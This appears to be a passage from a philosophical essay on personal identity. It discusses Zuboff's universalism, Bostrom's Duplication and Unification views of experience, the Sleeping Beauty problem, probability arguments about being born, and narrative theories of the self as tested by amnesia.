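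Living people might be too few and too different to form such chains. But then whether Ann was the same person as a fisherman in Peru would depend on whether enough other people happened to be in the states between theirs that night. The surgeons in Parfit's Combined Spectrum could also create people in any missing states.

Exact sameness is the only degree of likeness that could make two people one subject without making everyone that same subject. If Ann's state is exactly like the stranger's, and the stranger's is exactly like a third person's, then Ann's is exactly like the third person's.

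### One experience in two brains

Some philosophers think that two people in exactly the same mental state would be one subject. In *One Self*, Zuboff describes a thought experiment he thought of as a schoolboy in 1961. A mad scientist removes your brain and puts it at one end of an operating table, with a second brain that matches it in every detail at the other end. He feeds both brains the signals that yours would have received from your body, so you notice nothing. Most people would say that there are now two subjects having two exactly similar experiences.

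The scientist exchanges a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that the activity in both continues undisturbed. Presumably you have not moved to the other end of the table with that quarter, and it makes no sense to say that a quarter of you has moved. So you are still where you were. The second, third and fourth exchanges are just like the first. After the fourth, all the matter of your brain is at the far end of the table, but you seem to have stayed behind. Yet if the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and swapped them, everybody would say that you had moved.

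Both procedures produce the same arrangement and differ only in their history. Zuboff found it implausible that this difference could decide where you are. He concluded that from the beginning there had been only one subject and one experience, which occurred in both brains, so you were never at only one end of the table.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) gave the two positions the names philosophers now use. Duplication is the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and Unification is the view that they share one. He argues that Zuboff's story is no evidence against Duplication, because at every moment there are two working brains, each with its own stream of experience. We can say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter, but there are two streams either way.

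Suppose two chess clubs with the same rules swap members one at a time until each has all of the other's original members. People might argue about which club is now which, but there were two clubs throughout. Zuboff would object that you care where you wake up, and a club has no such concern. His puzzle is serious if there must always be an answer to the question of where you are. Parfit denied that there must be one. If he is right, the exchange shows only that a question about identity can lack an answer.

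History also matters more for ordinary things than Zuboff allows. Parfit mentions a wooden ship that people repair in harbour for fifty years, until none of the original wood remains. It is still the same ship. If someone had instead towed it away and moored an exact copy in its place, the copy would be a different ship, although the harbour would look the same.

Zuboff explains how one experience could be in two places by comparing it to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has one novel, with one hero, in two copies. If a customer burns one copy, the novel is still in the shop. In lectures, Zuboff has cut two copies down the spine and swapped their first halves, which changes the identity of the copies but leaves the novel unchanged. He suggests that an experience and its subject are like the novel and its hero, and that brains are like the copies.

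He drew comfort from this. If a meteorite kills you while you are reading a sentence, and someone exactly like you somewhere in the universe reads on, then you read on, even if that person lived a billion years earlier.

The comparison with a novel shows that Unification makes sense. A novel can be in two cities at once, and perhaps an experience can be too. If so, Leibniz's Law does not show that Ann and the stranger have two experiences just because they are in different cities. But an experience might instead be like a performance. An orchestra that plays a symphony on Friday and again on Saturday has played one symphony and given two performances. Likewise, when two people have exactly the same headache, we can count one type of headache or two individual headaches. The dispute is about which count matters.

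### Copying a brain in pain

Bostrom tries to settle this by asking what would follow from each view. He separates the question about experiences from the question about people. He says that one person might have two exactly similar experiences at the same time, and that two people might share a single experience.

Suppose somebody is considering copying a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy would create a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. If Unification is true, the copy would add no pain, so there would be no such reason against making it. Unification also implies that torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe.

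A copy of a brain state could also arise naturally. Bostrom cites evidence that the universe is probably infinite, and physical processes have some chance, however tiny, of producing a brain in any given state. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, we could therefore never add a pain or pleasure to the world, but Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can.

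His other argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, as about 2.7 K (2.7 degrees above absolute zero). Suppose, using an invented error rate, that one measurement in a million goes wrong, giving 3.1 K when the temperature is 2.7 K, or the reverse. Under Duplication, nearly everybody who takes a measurement sees 2.7 K if that is the real temperature, but only one in a million does if it is 3.1 K. Your own reading of 2.7 K is therefore about a million times more likely if the temperature really is 2.7 K.

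Suppose that Unification is true and that the universe contains every possible experience. Then each exact experience of reading 2.7 K or 3.1 K exists once, whatever the true temperature is. Experiences of reading 2.7 K are therefore just as common if 2.7 K is wrong as if it is right, so having one gives you no evidence about the temperature. This holds even if one reading can be experienced in more ways than the other, because that difference would be the same at either temperature.

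This is a stronger argument than the one about pain, because a claim can have unwelcome moral consequences and still be true. The moral question may not depend on how many experiences there are. *Replication Ethics* (2017), which is about running the same simulation of a mind several times, describes two views on which the repeats are worthless. The first is that the runs are not separate lives in any meaningful sense, which is close to Unification. The second is that each run has its own experiences but a repeat still adds nothing of value. Someone who held the second view would accept Duplication and have no objection to copying the brain in pain.

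A defender of Unification could try to explain how observations can still be evidence by giving more weight to an experience that occurs in more brains. The experience of reading 2.7 K would then get far more weight if the true temperature was 2.7 K. This works, but it relies on the number of brains, which was supposed not to matter. If that number matters for evidence, it is hard to see why it should not matter for pain, and the disagreement with Bostrom would then be mostly about the word "experience".

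Bostrom is less fair to Unification when he says that it would let your brain begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight and stop at 10:34. In his example, your brain enters a state at 10:32 that no other brain has ever been in. Zuboff holds that an experience occurs in every brain that is in the right state, just as a novel is in every copy. On his view, your brain would still have experiences after 10:34, but they would not add to the number of experiences in the world.

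### Fractions of an experience

If copying a brain produces a second experience, that experience must begin at some point. To find that point, Bostrom supposes that a computer could be conscious if it ran the right program, and imagines splitting such a computer in two along the length of its wires. He first draws an imaginary plane through each wire, then slips a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and finally moves the halves apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates things that are already independent, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in.

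No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change what the electricity does, only what would happen if somebody interfered. Before, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half, but now each half works alone. In Parfit's story of the duplicate on Mars, the man on Earth pinches himself and his duplicate feels nothing, which is why Parfit thinks they are two people. Bostrom's test is similar but doesn't require an actual pinch. Ann and the stranger pass it easily, because if a guest had spilled a drink on Ann at 1 am, the stranger would not have felt wet.

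Insulation can also come in degrees. If Bostrom insulates the parts one by one, then once a large enough piece of the machine is working in duplicate, a fragment of the experience will exist twice. He could instead put a barrier that blocks signals only some of the time in every wire at once, and slowly make it more reliable. No fragment would then separate before the others. He suggests there might be, say, 1.78 experiences, all exactly alike.

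Bostrom argues that even if Unification were true, a single computer could have a fraction of an experience, absurd as that seems. Suppose that each of its parts gives the right output with a probability of 0.99. The chance that 1,000 operations in a row all go right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. On a lucky run, the machine goes through the same steps as a perfect one. If the outputs were pure chance, we would not say that the machine was running the program at all. There is no obvious level of reliability between these extremes at which the experience would vanish, so Bostrom proposes that its quantity shrinks gradually as the parts become less reliable, and a machine might have, for example, 0.85 of an experience.

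A person who had 0.85 of an experience would notice no difference. Colours would not fade, and pains would not get duller. Bostrom says that when a pain goes from 1 unit to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person is in pain instead of two.

Bostrom uses the idea against an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined replacing a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. Chalmers argued that if the man's experience faded along the way, his bright reds might turn to pale pink without his noticing, which is hard to believe. Bostrom replies that the quantity of the man's experience could decrease while the reds stayed equally bright.

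Bostrom's conclusion rests on his assumption about computers, and some philosophers have used the case to argue against that assumption. If a sheet of insulation can double the pain in a machine without changing anything the machine does, perhaps running a program is not what produces pain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to computer consciousness, calls this the "slicing problem", a name from Percy and Gomez-Emilsson, whose example is a water-based computer. The survey also describes Shiller's puzzle about a machine that switches back and forth between the steps of two programs. It is unclear whether this would produce two experiences, a blend of both or no coherent experience.

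Bostrom himself mentions the alternative that in the intermediate cases there is no fact about whether the program is running once or twice. That seems at least as good as fractions. It resembles Parfit's view of the middle of his spectrum, and it doesn't require us to believe in a difference that no subject could feel.

### Two people in a stupor

Nobody has an exact duplicate, so the dispute may seem of little practical importance for sober people. It seems more important for people who are barely conscious, because there is less in their minds to differ. Two sober guests at a party see the room from different places and have different worries about work, but two people slumped in armchairs in different cities, aware only of warmth and a dull heaviness, might be much more alike.

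How alike they are depends on how finely we describe them. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a complete description takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers for a sober experience and only 10 for a stupor. Then there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible stupors. If a million people are in a stupor at once, spread evenly over these states, each state contains nearly a thousand of them. Sober people have 2 to the power of 1,000 possible states, a number with 302 digits, so two of them will almost never match by chance. On this description, Unification implies that the million people in a stupor have only about a thousand experiences between them, while a million sober people have a million.

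If we describe their brains instead, no two people match. Bostrom's duplicates are alike down to their atoms, and no two human brains are. We could also describe people much more coarsely, as the anaesthetists' scale does with its four grades, but nobody thinks that everyone now under moderate sedation is having a single shared experience.

The defender of Unification has to say which description is right. The natural choice captures everything about what the experience is like and nothing else. But it is difficult to say when two experiences are exactly alike in this sense. It isn't enough that nobody could tell them apart, because a person may be unable to tell a first shade of red from a second, or the second from a third, and still see that the first and third differ. If we counted indistinguishable experiences as the same, the chain of near-matches would return.

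People in a stupor also miss many differences that a sober person would notice, so two of them giving the same mumbled report is poor evidence that their experiences match. Many of the sleepers whom Michalak and colleagues woke couldn't say what they had been experiencing, but they hadn't necessarily all been having the same experience. Ten answers may seem enough to describe the stupor only because we know of just ten questions to ask.

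Experiences can differ in what they are about as well as in how they feel. Ann at 1 am is angry with a particular man about a particular loan. The stranger may feel just as angry, but with a different man, and if the stranger's loan was really a gift, her belief that he owes her money is false while Ann's is true. So their beliefs differ even if their feelings match perfectly. In a stupor, people may have no such beliefs left to distinguish them. This gives some support to the idea that deep intoxication makes minds more alike, though only because it removes most of what was in them.

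People also fall into a stupor by degrees, but Bostrom warns against treating this as a case of the shrinking quantity of experience he describes. When we drift into sleep or go under an anaesthetic, our awareness breaks into smaller, briefer and vaguer fragments. This changes what the experience is like, but it is not obvious that the quantity of any particular experience changes as well.

Unification about subjects leads to further trouble when people wake up. Suppose that Ann and the stranger match perfectly for one minute and are therefore one subject during that minute. Ann's brain and body carry on into the morning, so that subject is the woman who wakes with the headache. The stranger's brain and body also carry on, so that subject is the woman who wakes in the other city. By transitivity the two women are one subject before and after the minute as well as during it, yet one may have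 a headache while the other feels fine.

One way out is to say that two subjects shared one experience for a minute, which Bostrom allows as a possibility. In that case, being alike did not make the two people one subject. Zuboff instead accepts that one subject can both have a headache and not have one, in bodies that do not communicate. This leads him to universalism, the view that there is only one subject, who has every experience. But he can no longer rely on exact sameness, because the women are no longer alike in the morning.

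### The same state twice in one life

Amnesia can put one person in the same mental state twice. Ann may ask her friend for the money at ten to one, forget doing so, and ask again at one o'clock in the same words and with the same annoyance. Her two states would not match exactly, since the music has changed and she has had another drink, but an exact match is possible in principle.

A tidier version is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the American philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings seem the same to her, so she can't tell which day it is. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

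Elga's answer is one third. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin without changing anything. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are equally likely. David Lewis's answer is one half, because that was the right answer on Sunday and she has learned nothing since that bears on the coin.

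The problem requires only that she can't tell her wakings apart, but suppose the drug also returns her brain to exactly the same state. If Duplication is true, she has two waking experiences after tails and one after heads. If Unification is true, she has one either way, and after tails it occurs on two days. Zuboff thinks an experience can recur at different times, just as it can in different brains.

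If the researchers repeat the experiment for 1,000 weeks, there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. A third of all wakings therefore follow heads, and this is a common argument for Elga's answer. Someone who believes in Unification and counts experiences can't use it. If all 1,500 wakings are exactly alike, then on their view there is only one experience, and it follows both heads and tails. The 2.7 K reading raises the same problem. This problem doesn't prove Elga right, because Lewis's reason for his answer had nothing to do with counting experiences.

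If the researchers prick her finger each time she wakes, Unification implies that Tuesday's prick adds no pain, provided it feels exactly like the first. Yet the needle goes in again and she winces again. On Sunday she might not care much about a brief pain she will forget, but it would be strange for her to think there will be no second pain.

*Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) goes to the opposite extreme. It agrees with Duplication that an exact copy of a brain would have a separate consciousness. It then argues that since the same structure can support different consciousnesses, a brain that stopped completely and started again would also have a new one. This would mean that an anaesthetic deep enough to stop the brain replaces the patient with somebody else. But the first claim does not support the second, because a copy has different matter and a different history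 from the original brain, while a restarted brain keeps both.

Sleeping Beauty is the same woman on Monday and Tuesday for the ordinary reasons that she has the same body and brain and nearly all the same beliefs. If a researcher leaves a radio on in her room on Tuesday, her experiences on the two wakings no longer match, but she is still the woman who woke on Monday.

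## The argument that forgotten experience points to a single subject

In the brain-exchange story, subjects had to be exact copies to be the same. Zuboff drops this requirement in the second part of *One Self* and argues that everyone who has any experience is the same subject. His case for this universalism relies heavily on ordinary forgetting.

### A bite of breakfast

Zuboff asks readers to think of the fifth bite of the breakfast they ate 38 days ago. Nobody remembers it, and by now it has almost no connection with the rest of your mind. But you tasted it, and the taste was yours, so remembering an experience can't be what makes it yours. He calls the joining of experiences in one mind "integration" and says that it "can only reveal experience as mine".

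This is a cleaner case against the simple memory account than Ann's blackout, because it involves no alcohol and nobody has a motive to disown eating breakfast. We forget most of our experiences, as we forget that bite. If forgetting an experience meant it was no longer ours, very few of last year's experiences would be ours.

Zuboff then asks why an experience must have happened in your body to be yours, if it can be yours without any link to your present awareness. A nervous system collects only certain experiences, and he thinks we mistake the limits of that collection for our own. Similarly, people who had seen only one red object might suppose that anything red must have that object's shape.

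But Ann doesn't feel the stranger's headache. Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025) answers this objection by comparing the headache to a forgotten dream. Most people have elaborate dreams that they forget by morning, and while dreaming they forget their waking lives. They can't recall either set of experiences during the other, yet both belong to one person. On this view, the stranger's headache is Ann's in the same way. One objection is that a person's experiences can be cut off from each other only at different times. The essay replies that if this can happen at different times, perhaps it can also happen in different places.

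Perhaps it can, but forgotten dreams show only that being unaware of an experience doesn't make it somebody else's, not that it is yours. The bite also has links to you that a stranger's bite lacks. Your hand lifted the fork, and the taste reached your brain and may have persuaded you to take a sixth bite. An unbroken physical history connects that brain with the one you have now, just as one connects Ann shouting at 1 am with Ann holding her head at 9.

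*Another Argument for Animalism* discusses the "thinking animal argument", which would explain why the bite was yours. There is a human animal in your chair, it is thinking, and you are the thing thinking there, so you are the animal that ate the bite.

Universalists reply that no physical feature is essential to us. Nautilus points out that the body replaces its materials over the years, and that many people can imagine surviving a machine that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. But replacing a thing's materials need not break its history, as with Parfit's ship, whereas the copying machine does, which is why people disagree about whether anyone survives it.

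A shared body might also not be enough to establish a single subject. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* imagines a man whose body a "Nighttime Mitty" uses to fight crime. The daytime man would see Nighttime Mitty as some lucky person living out his dream. The paper grants that you would be your own sleepwalker, if only because the body is the same, but calls this "a sort of extension by courtesy". Ann's identity doesn't depend on this extension, since her beliefs and character also lasted until morning. It would matter more for Sleidan, who is supposed to have kept little except his body.

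### A concert and an evening's study

Zuboff's divided-brain case, which he adapted from Parfit, concerns a single moment, so the experiences in it are not separated by time. Suppose you can press a button that numbs the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves joining the two halves of your brain. Tonight the radio is broadcasting a concert you have long wanted to hear, but you also have dreary material to study. You arrange for the music to reach only the right half of your brain and the study tapes only the left, and you press the button. What kind of evening will you have?

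Zuboff argues that you can't enjoy only the concert or suffer only the studying, because nothing favours one half of your brain over the other. You also can't experience nothing, because if a stroke had disabled either half, you would certainly have had the experience in the remaining one, and here both halves are working. He concludes that you will have both experiences, and that each will falsely seem to be all you experienced that evening.

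Jalal and Ramachandran (2017), in *The Twin Vantage Point Paradox*, give a version that involves pain. An experimenter offers you $100 to let him touch your hand with a hot rod, and you refuse. He then offers to numb your corpus callosum beforehand and burn only your left hand. You might now agree, because the left half of your brain does the talking and will no longer receive pain from that hand. But before the numbing, you are also the half that will receive it. On Zuboff's view, it is a mistake to agree so calmly, because you will feel the burn as well as talk without feeling it.

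One objection is that one mind could not be in two bodies, because if one twin stood on hot coals and the other on a glacier, some global consciousness would have to feel heat and cold together. A universalist can reply that the same subject feels the heat and the cold, but no experience contains both, just as no experience contains both the concert and the studying. Zuboff says explicitly that having one subject doesn't connect people's nerves or carry messages between them.

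The concert is a good reply to the claim that a subject must feel together everything she feels at one time. Universalism needs much more support than that. Parfit could say that once we know what each half hears, no further question about "you" remains. An animalist could say that one human animal hears the concert with one half of its brain and studies with the other. The halves also shared an afternoon, and you may remember both the music and the tapes when the anaesthetic wears off. Ann and the stranger share no such past or future.

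### What makes an experience "mine"

To extend his argument to other people, Zuboff needs to explain what makes an experience yours. His answer is immediacy, the first-person way in which every experience is present to whoever has it, which is close to what others call the minimal self. In a shorter essay, he asks what else about your present experience could have been different. You might have been seeing other colours or having a wild dream, or you might have eaten different food for years, so that your body contained none of its present atoms. The experience would still have felt like yours. Zuboff argues that only immediacy can't be taken away, because a pain that nobody felt from the inside would not hurt. Since all experience has immediacy, he concludes that all experience is yours.

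Zuboff reaches the same conclusion by small steps. If one of your atoms, memories or genes had been different, he argues, you would still have existed, and fully. The same is true of one more difference, and so on through every possible conscious being. Parfit's Combined Spectrum has much the same steps, but Parfit thinks that in the middle cases it is an empty question whether the person is you. Zuboff disagrees because he thinks a subject is either wholly present in an experience or absent from it, though he allows that bodies and minds can be partly the same.

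He also denies that this is the old puzzle about the heap of sand. He compares it instead to Newton's cannonball, which is fired faster and faster until it circles the earth like the moon. Its matter doesn't turn from earthly into heavenly at any speed, because speed never had anything to do with that distinction. Likewise, he says, no change of memory or genes turns you into someone else, because memory and genes never made you who you are. The comparison fairly illustrates his conclusion, but only someone who already accepts that immediacy alone makes you who you are has a reason to prefer it to the heap.

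The larger difficulty is that things can share a quality without being one thing. Many objects are red, but they are not all the same object. Zuboff's comparison of "me" with "here" also seems to count against him. Every place is "here" to the people in it, and no place is "here" in itself, but there are still many places. He accepts that there are many places and many organisms, but denies that any organism is exclusively *me*. One can agree with that and still take "I" to be a word like "here", which refers to a different subject when a different person says it.

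An objector can say that Ann's experiences are present to Ann, while the stranger's are present to the stranger. Nautilus replies by examining what this "Ann" is. Introspection finds no soul, and Ann could lose almost any of her physical or mental features and still be herself. Only a featureless point of view remains, and it would be indistinguishable from the stranger's, so on the shared view the two are the same.

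But two things can be indistinguishable and still be two, if philosophers who think there could be two perfectly matching spheres are right. The two points of view are also in different skulls. A universalist will say that the skull belongs to the organism and not to the subject, but an animalist will say that the subject is the organism. We can't tell the subjects apart only because the argument leaves out everything that distinguishes them.

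### The odds against being born

Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* notes that Zuboff considers a probability argument decisive. The argument begins with you finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. One person tells you that your host dropped a box of double-headed coins, and another says the coins were fair. The probability that a thousand fair coins would all land heads is (1/2)^1000, or about 1 in 10^301.

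A case with fewer coins shows how strong this evidence is. A sceptic might begin with odds of 999 to 1 against trick coins. Each head doubles the odds in favour of trick coins, because a head is certain if the coins are double-headed and has a chance of one half if they are fair.

| Coins, all heads | Odds in favour of double-headed coins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999, or about even |
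| 20 | about 1,050 to 1 |
| 1,000 | about 10^298 to 1 |

Zuboff says that double-headed coins are 2^1000 times more likely, which is right if the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. With a thousand coins, those initial odds hardly matter.

He then applies the same reasoning to birth. He assumes that about 200 million sperm cells compete at each conception, and that on the ordinary view a different sperm would have produced somebody else. Your parents then had a 1 in 200 million chance of conceiving you. They had to be conceived too, and the three conceptions together bring the chance down to 1 in 8 septillion (8 followed by 24 zeros). *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, an online post that reproduces the opening of his book *Finding Myself* (2025), adds that 37 conceptions are enough to make your birth less likely than the thousand heads. You and your ancestors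 back to your great-great-grandparents account for 31 of them. If universalism is true, you were certain to exist as long as anyone was conscious.

Philosophers dispute the premise that a different sperm would have produced a different person. Saul Kripke asked how a person who came from a totally different sperm and egg could be this very woman, Queen Elizabeth. Kahn (2025) examines defences of the premise in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*. Without the premise, there are more than two theories to compare. You might have been whichever child your mother had that month, for example, which would make your birth less surprising without implying that you are everyone.

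A more familiar reply is that someone has to win a lottery, and that only people who were born can wonder at their luck. Zuboff answers by imagining a hotel full of drugged sleepers, where the organisers play one of two games. In the hard game, they toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. In the easy game, they wake everyone. If you wake up, you should conclude that they almost certainly played the easy game. A visitor whom the organisers always take to a room where someone is awake can't tell which game they played. Zuboff thinks that you are in the visitor's position when you look at other people, but in the sleeper's position when you consider yourself. According to a summary on PhilPeople, he argues more generally in a 2000 paper that a winner and an onlooker with the same information can rightly disagree about how improbable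 the win was.

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who runs Closer To Truth, put the lottery objection to Zuboff. Zuboff replied that it doesn't explain why you exist instead of someone else, just as it doesn't explain why one particular sleeper woke in the hard game. Kuhn still endorses the objection but says he is not comfortable with it.

The hotel differs from birth because each sleeper has a body and a room before the organisers toss any coins, so there is a definite person who might never wake. Ann did not exist before her conception, so it is unclear what "I" refers to when she says, "It was very unlikely that I would exist."

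If "I" means whoever is speaking, then "I exist" is true whenever anyone says it, and is equally certain on both theories. If "I" means the organism that grew from one particular sperm and egg, its birth was equally improbable on both theories, because Zuboff says that the theories can agree completely about the organisms. So "I exist" changes the odds between the theories only if "I" names a subject that Ann can identify without reference to any organism, and that might never have existed. Zuboff thinks that the immediacy of her experience lets her identify such a subject. But any other child of her parents would have had experiences with the same immediacy and said the same thing, so her evidence is only that somebody is having this sort of experience.

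*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* makes a related point against the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued that your existing now is evidence that you will live again. In a simplified version of its example, either a thousand people each tossed a numbered coin or only the first ten did. Someone hands you one of the tossed coins with the number hidden. It is number 412, which nobody tossed if only ten people tossed coins. So if you could count "this very coin was tossed" as evidence, whichever coin it is, you would have refuted the ten-person theory without learning anything. You know only that you are holding a coin that someone tossed, which was certain all along.

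Huemer has a good answer to the claim that your existence can never be evidence, which is that it is obviously evidence that your parents were not infertile. Similarly, if fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you should suspect a plot to keep you alive. The paper responds to the marksmen example by adding amnesia. If you fainted before they fired and woke up remembering nothing, you would still know that you existed, but you would have no reason to suspect a plot unless you learned that you had faced a firing squad.

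For the infertile parents, the paper distinguishes between claims whose subject changes with the speaker, such as "my parents were infertile", and theories that are true or false for everyone alike. It allows the speaker's existence to affect the probability of the first kind of claim but not the second. Universalism is a theory about everyone, so the paper's reasoning would also apply to Zuboff's argument. Whether probabilities work this way is disputed, and a critic of the online post connects the dispute with Zuboff's argument, which treats you as a random sample from all possible people, including those who were never born. A drawback of that assumption is that it also favours any theory of the universe that predicts more observers, before anyone has done an experiment.

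Universalism would also undermine the reasoning in the hotel. Zuboff accepts that if universalism is true, someone who wakes there can't infer that the organisers played the easy game, because he would have woken as somebody in either case. Zuboff can still use the hotel to argue that the ordinary view fails by its own standards. But universalism has the same problem that Bostrom found in Unification, since observations that ought to be evidence no longer are.

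### One subject, one for each life or one for each moment

In *I Am You*, Kolak (2004) sorts the possible views into three. Closed individualism is the everyday belief that each of us is a separate person who lasts through a life. Empty individualism, which Kolak attributes to the Buddha, David Hume and Parfit, denies that there are lasting persons in this sense. Open individualism, Kolak's own view, is the same as universalism.

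Parfit doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, since he thought the question of whether someone survives usually has an answer. The table uses a bolder version of the empty view, on which we are a different person at each moment (Herrán 2021, *Empty, Open and Closed Individualism*).

| View | Is the woman at 1 am the woman at 9? | Is Ann the same subject as the stranger? | Whose was the forgotten quarrel? |
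|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: one subject per life | Yes, unless memory sets the limits of a life | No | Ann's, with the same exception |
| Empty: a new subject at each moment | No, but the two are closely linked | No, unless exact likeness is enough | A series of earlier subjects' |
| Open: one subject for all | Yes | Yes | Everyone's |

The blackout makes no difference to whether Ann is the woman who lived through the evening on either the empty view or the open view. On the empty view, she would not be that woman even if she remembered the whole evening, and on the open view, she would be that woman even if she had lost all her memories.

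Edralis's *Awareness Monism (9/11)* describes how Kolak defends that last claim with an imaginary disease called Memoraids. The disease slowly destroys a patient's memories and personality, replaces them with new ones, and brings a period of intense pain. Kolak says that if he had it, he would fear the pain but not death. This is nearly Williams's story of the torturer. The patient keeps the same body throughout, so fear of the pain supports the view that we go where our bodies go at least as well as it supports Kolak's.

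Under universalism, whether two people are the same subject depends on neither memory nor similarity. A stranger who matches Ann in every thought at 1 am is the same subject as Ann, but so are a sober fisherman in Peru and the friend she is shouting at. Zuboff's view therefore doesn't support the suspicion that drink or amnesia brings two minds closer to being one, since it holds that they were already one subject before the drinking or memory loss.

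Edralis thinks that Kolak and Parfit mostly disagree about words, because Parfit uses "person" for a human being with a particular psychology and Kolak uses it for the bare subject. That is plausible for much of what they say about identity, but universalists also draw practical conclusions. Zuboff says that retribution makes no sense if the criminal and the victim are the same subject, and that self-interest should extend to every conscious being. Suppose Ann has one painkiller on the morning after the party and could give it to the stranger. If she is purely selfish, then on the ordinary view she should take it herself, but on Zuboff's view it should go to whichever of them has the worse headache.

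## Whether a mind needs a life story: theories and amnesic patients

Zuboff reduces a subject to the immediacy of her experience, which leaves out everything that distinguishes Ann from anybody else. Narrative theorists start with what he leaves out. They hold that people understand themselves through the stories of their lives, and some add that without such a story there would be no self. Ann's story includes a childhood, a job and a loan, but she adds nothing to it between 11 and 2. Some people with amnesia add almost nothing to theirs for decades, and researchers have studied them closely enough to test parts of the theory.

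### Three claims about life stories

The weakest claim about life stories is that they shape who someone is. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as a loyal friend will take a broken promise harder than one who expects little of people. A stronger claim is that nobody is a person without a story, because a person must see her past as something she answers for and her future as something she can plan. The strongest claim is that without a story there is no distinct subject, so nobody would be there to feel a headache.

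Hardly anyone disputes the weakest claim. Krueger, in *The Who and the How of Experience*, describes it as the view that narratives enhance a self that already exists. He contrasts this with the view that narratives constitute the self. His example of the weaker view is the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought we are at most co-authors of our stories, since our families and communities began them before we arrived. MacIntyre said he was not making narrative more fundamental than personal identity.

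Schechtman mainly defends the claim about persons. In her view, individuals become persons by organising their experience into a narrative of the right form. They don't have to write it down or tell it to anyone, but their past has to bear on their present as earlier chapters bear on later ones. Ann, for example, remembers lending the money and therefore expects it back. Schechtman also requires that they can explain parts of the story when asked, and that it broadly fits the facts.

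This last condition rules out the vase that Ann never smashed, but checking her story against the facts brings back Butler's circle. Schechtman can accept this, because she is mostly asking which actions and traits are truly someone's own, which she thinks is a matter of degree. According to Zahavi's *The Time of the Self* (2012), she holds that for a past experience to be fully one's own, one must not only remember it from the inside but also care about it and make it part of one's story. The quarrel would then hardly belong to Ann when she wakes, and would belong to her more once she has heard about it and felt ashamed. This describes well how she comes to terms with the quarrel, but it doesn't settle whether she was the person shouting.

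The American philosopher David Velleman argues that people can make the stories they tell about themselves true by acting them out. Ann, for example, announces that she is going to have it out with her friend, and then does so partly because she has said she will. These stories don't have to cover a whole life. Many are about things as small as answering the phone, and most never enter anyone's autobiography. His claim is therefore about what it takes to be an agent who directs her own behaviour, and someone whose memory lasts only a few minutes could be such an agent.

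The American philosopher Daniel Dennett comes closest to the strongest claim. Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, explains that Dennett compares a self to a centre of gravity. Physicists use that point to work out when an object will tip over, though no particle of the object need be there. A self is likewise the point where all the stories told about a person, by herself and by others, meet. Dennett thinks we don't control these stories, writing that "for the most part we don't spin them; they spin us". He adds that the stories produce human consciousness as well as the self.

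But Dennett also allows that every living thing has a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, with or without language. And if a self is a useful fiction, as he thinks, then someone who loses her life story loses a fiction, but it doesn't follow that she stops feeling the pain of a headache.

The British philosopher Galen Strawson distinguishes the psychological claim that people experience their lives as narratives from the ethical claim that it is good to do so, a distinction Summa and Fuchs (2015) use in *Self-experience in Dementia*. He rejects both claims. He reports that he has no sense of his life as a story, and little sense that the self he is now aware of was there in the distant past, although he knows that the human being was. He thinks many people are like him and that their lives are no worse for it.

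Strawson's evidence is mainly his own case and those of some writers he admires. Schechtman can reply that a narrative may be implicit, guiding what a person does without coming to mind. Krueger objects that a narrative hidden in unconscious brain processes is not something people share with each other, and that it is unclear why it should matter more than any other unconscious process. The reply could also make the theory too easy to satisfy. Strawson presumably pays his debts and keeps his appointments. If that is enough for an implicit narrative, almost no adult could be a counterexample, and the claim that persons need stories has very little content.

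### The bare sense of "mine"

Zahavi and Gallagher think that a storyteller must already be a subject. Both call this basic subject the minimal self, which Gallagher defines as "unextended in time". Zahavi asks readers to imagine seeing a green frog, then seeing a yellow banana, and then remembering the banana. Both the object and the kind of experience change. Yet he thinks the first experience differs from the last much less radically than either differs from someone else's, because all three are present to you in the first person. This first-person presence concerns how you have an experience, not what the experience contains, so it isn't an extra quality like scarlet or sour. Zahavi and Kriegel write in *For-Me-Ness* that whatever it is like for me to have an experience, it is for me that it is like that.

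If they are right, stories can't create subjects, since a creature needs a point of view before it can tell a story about what it has been through. Krueger supports this with experiments in which infants less than an hour old seemed to imitate adults' faces without ever having seen their own, which he takes as a sign of bodily self-awareness before language. The experiments are now poor evidence, because a 2016 study that tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first weeks found no sign of such imitation. But the argument doesn't depend on them, since a newborn who can't imitate a face can still feel hungry.

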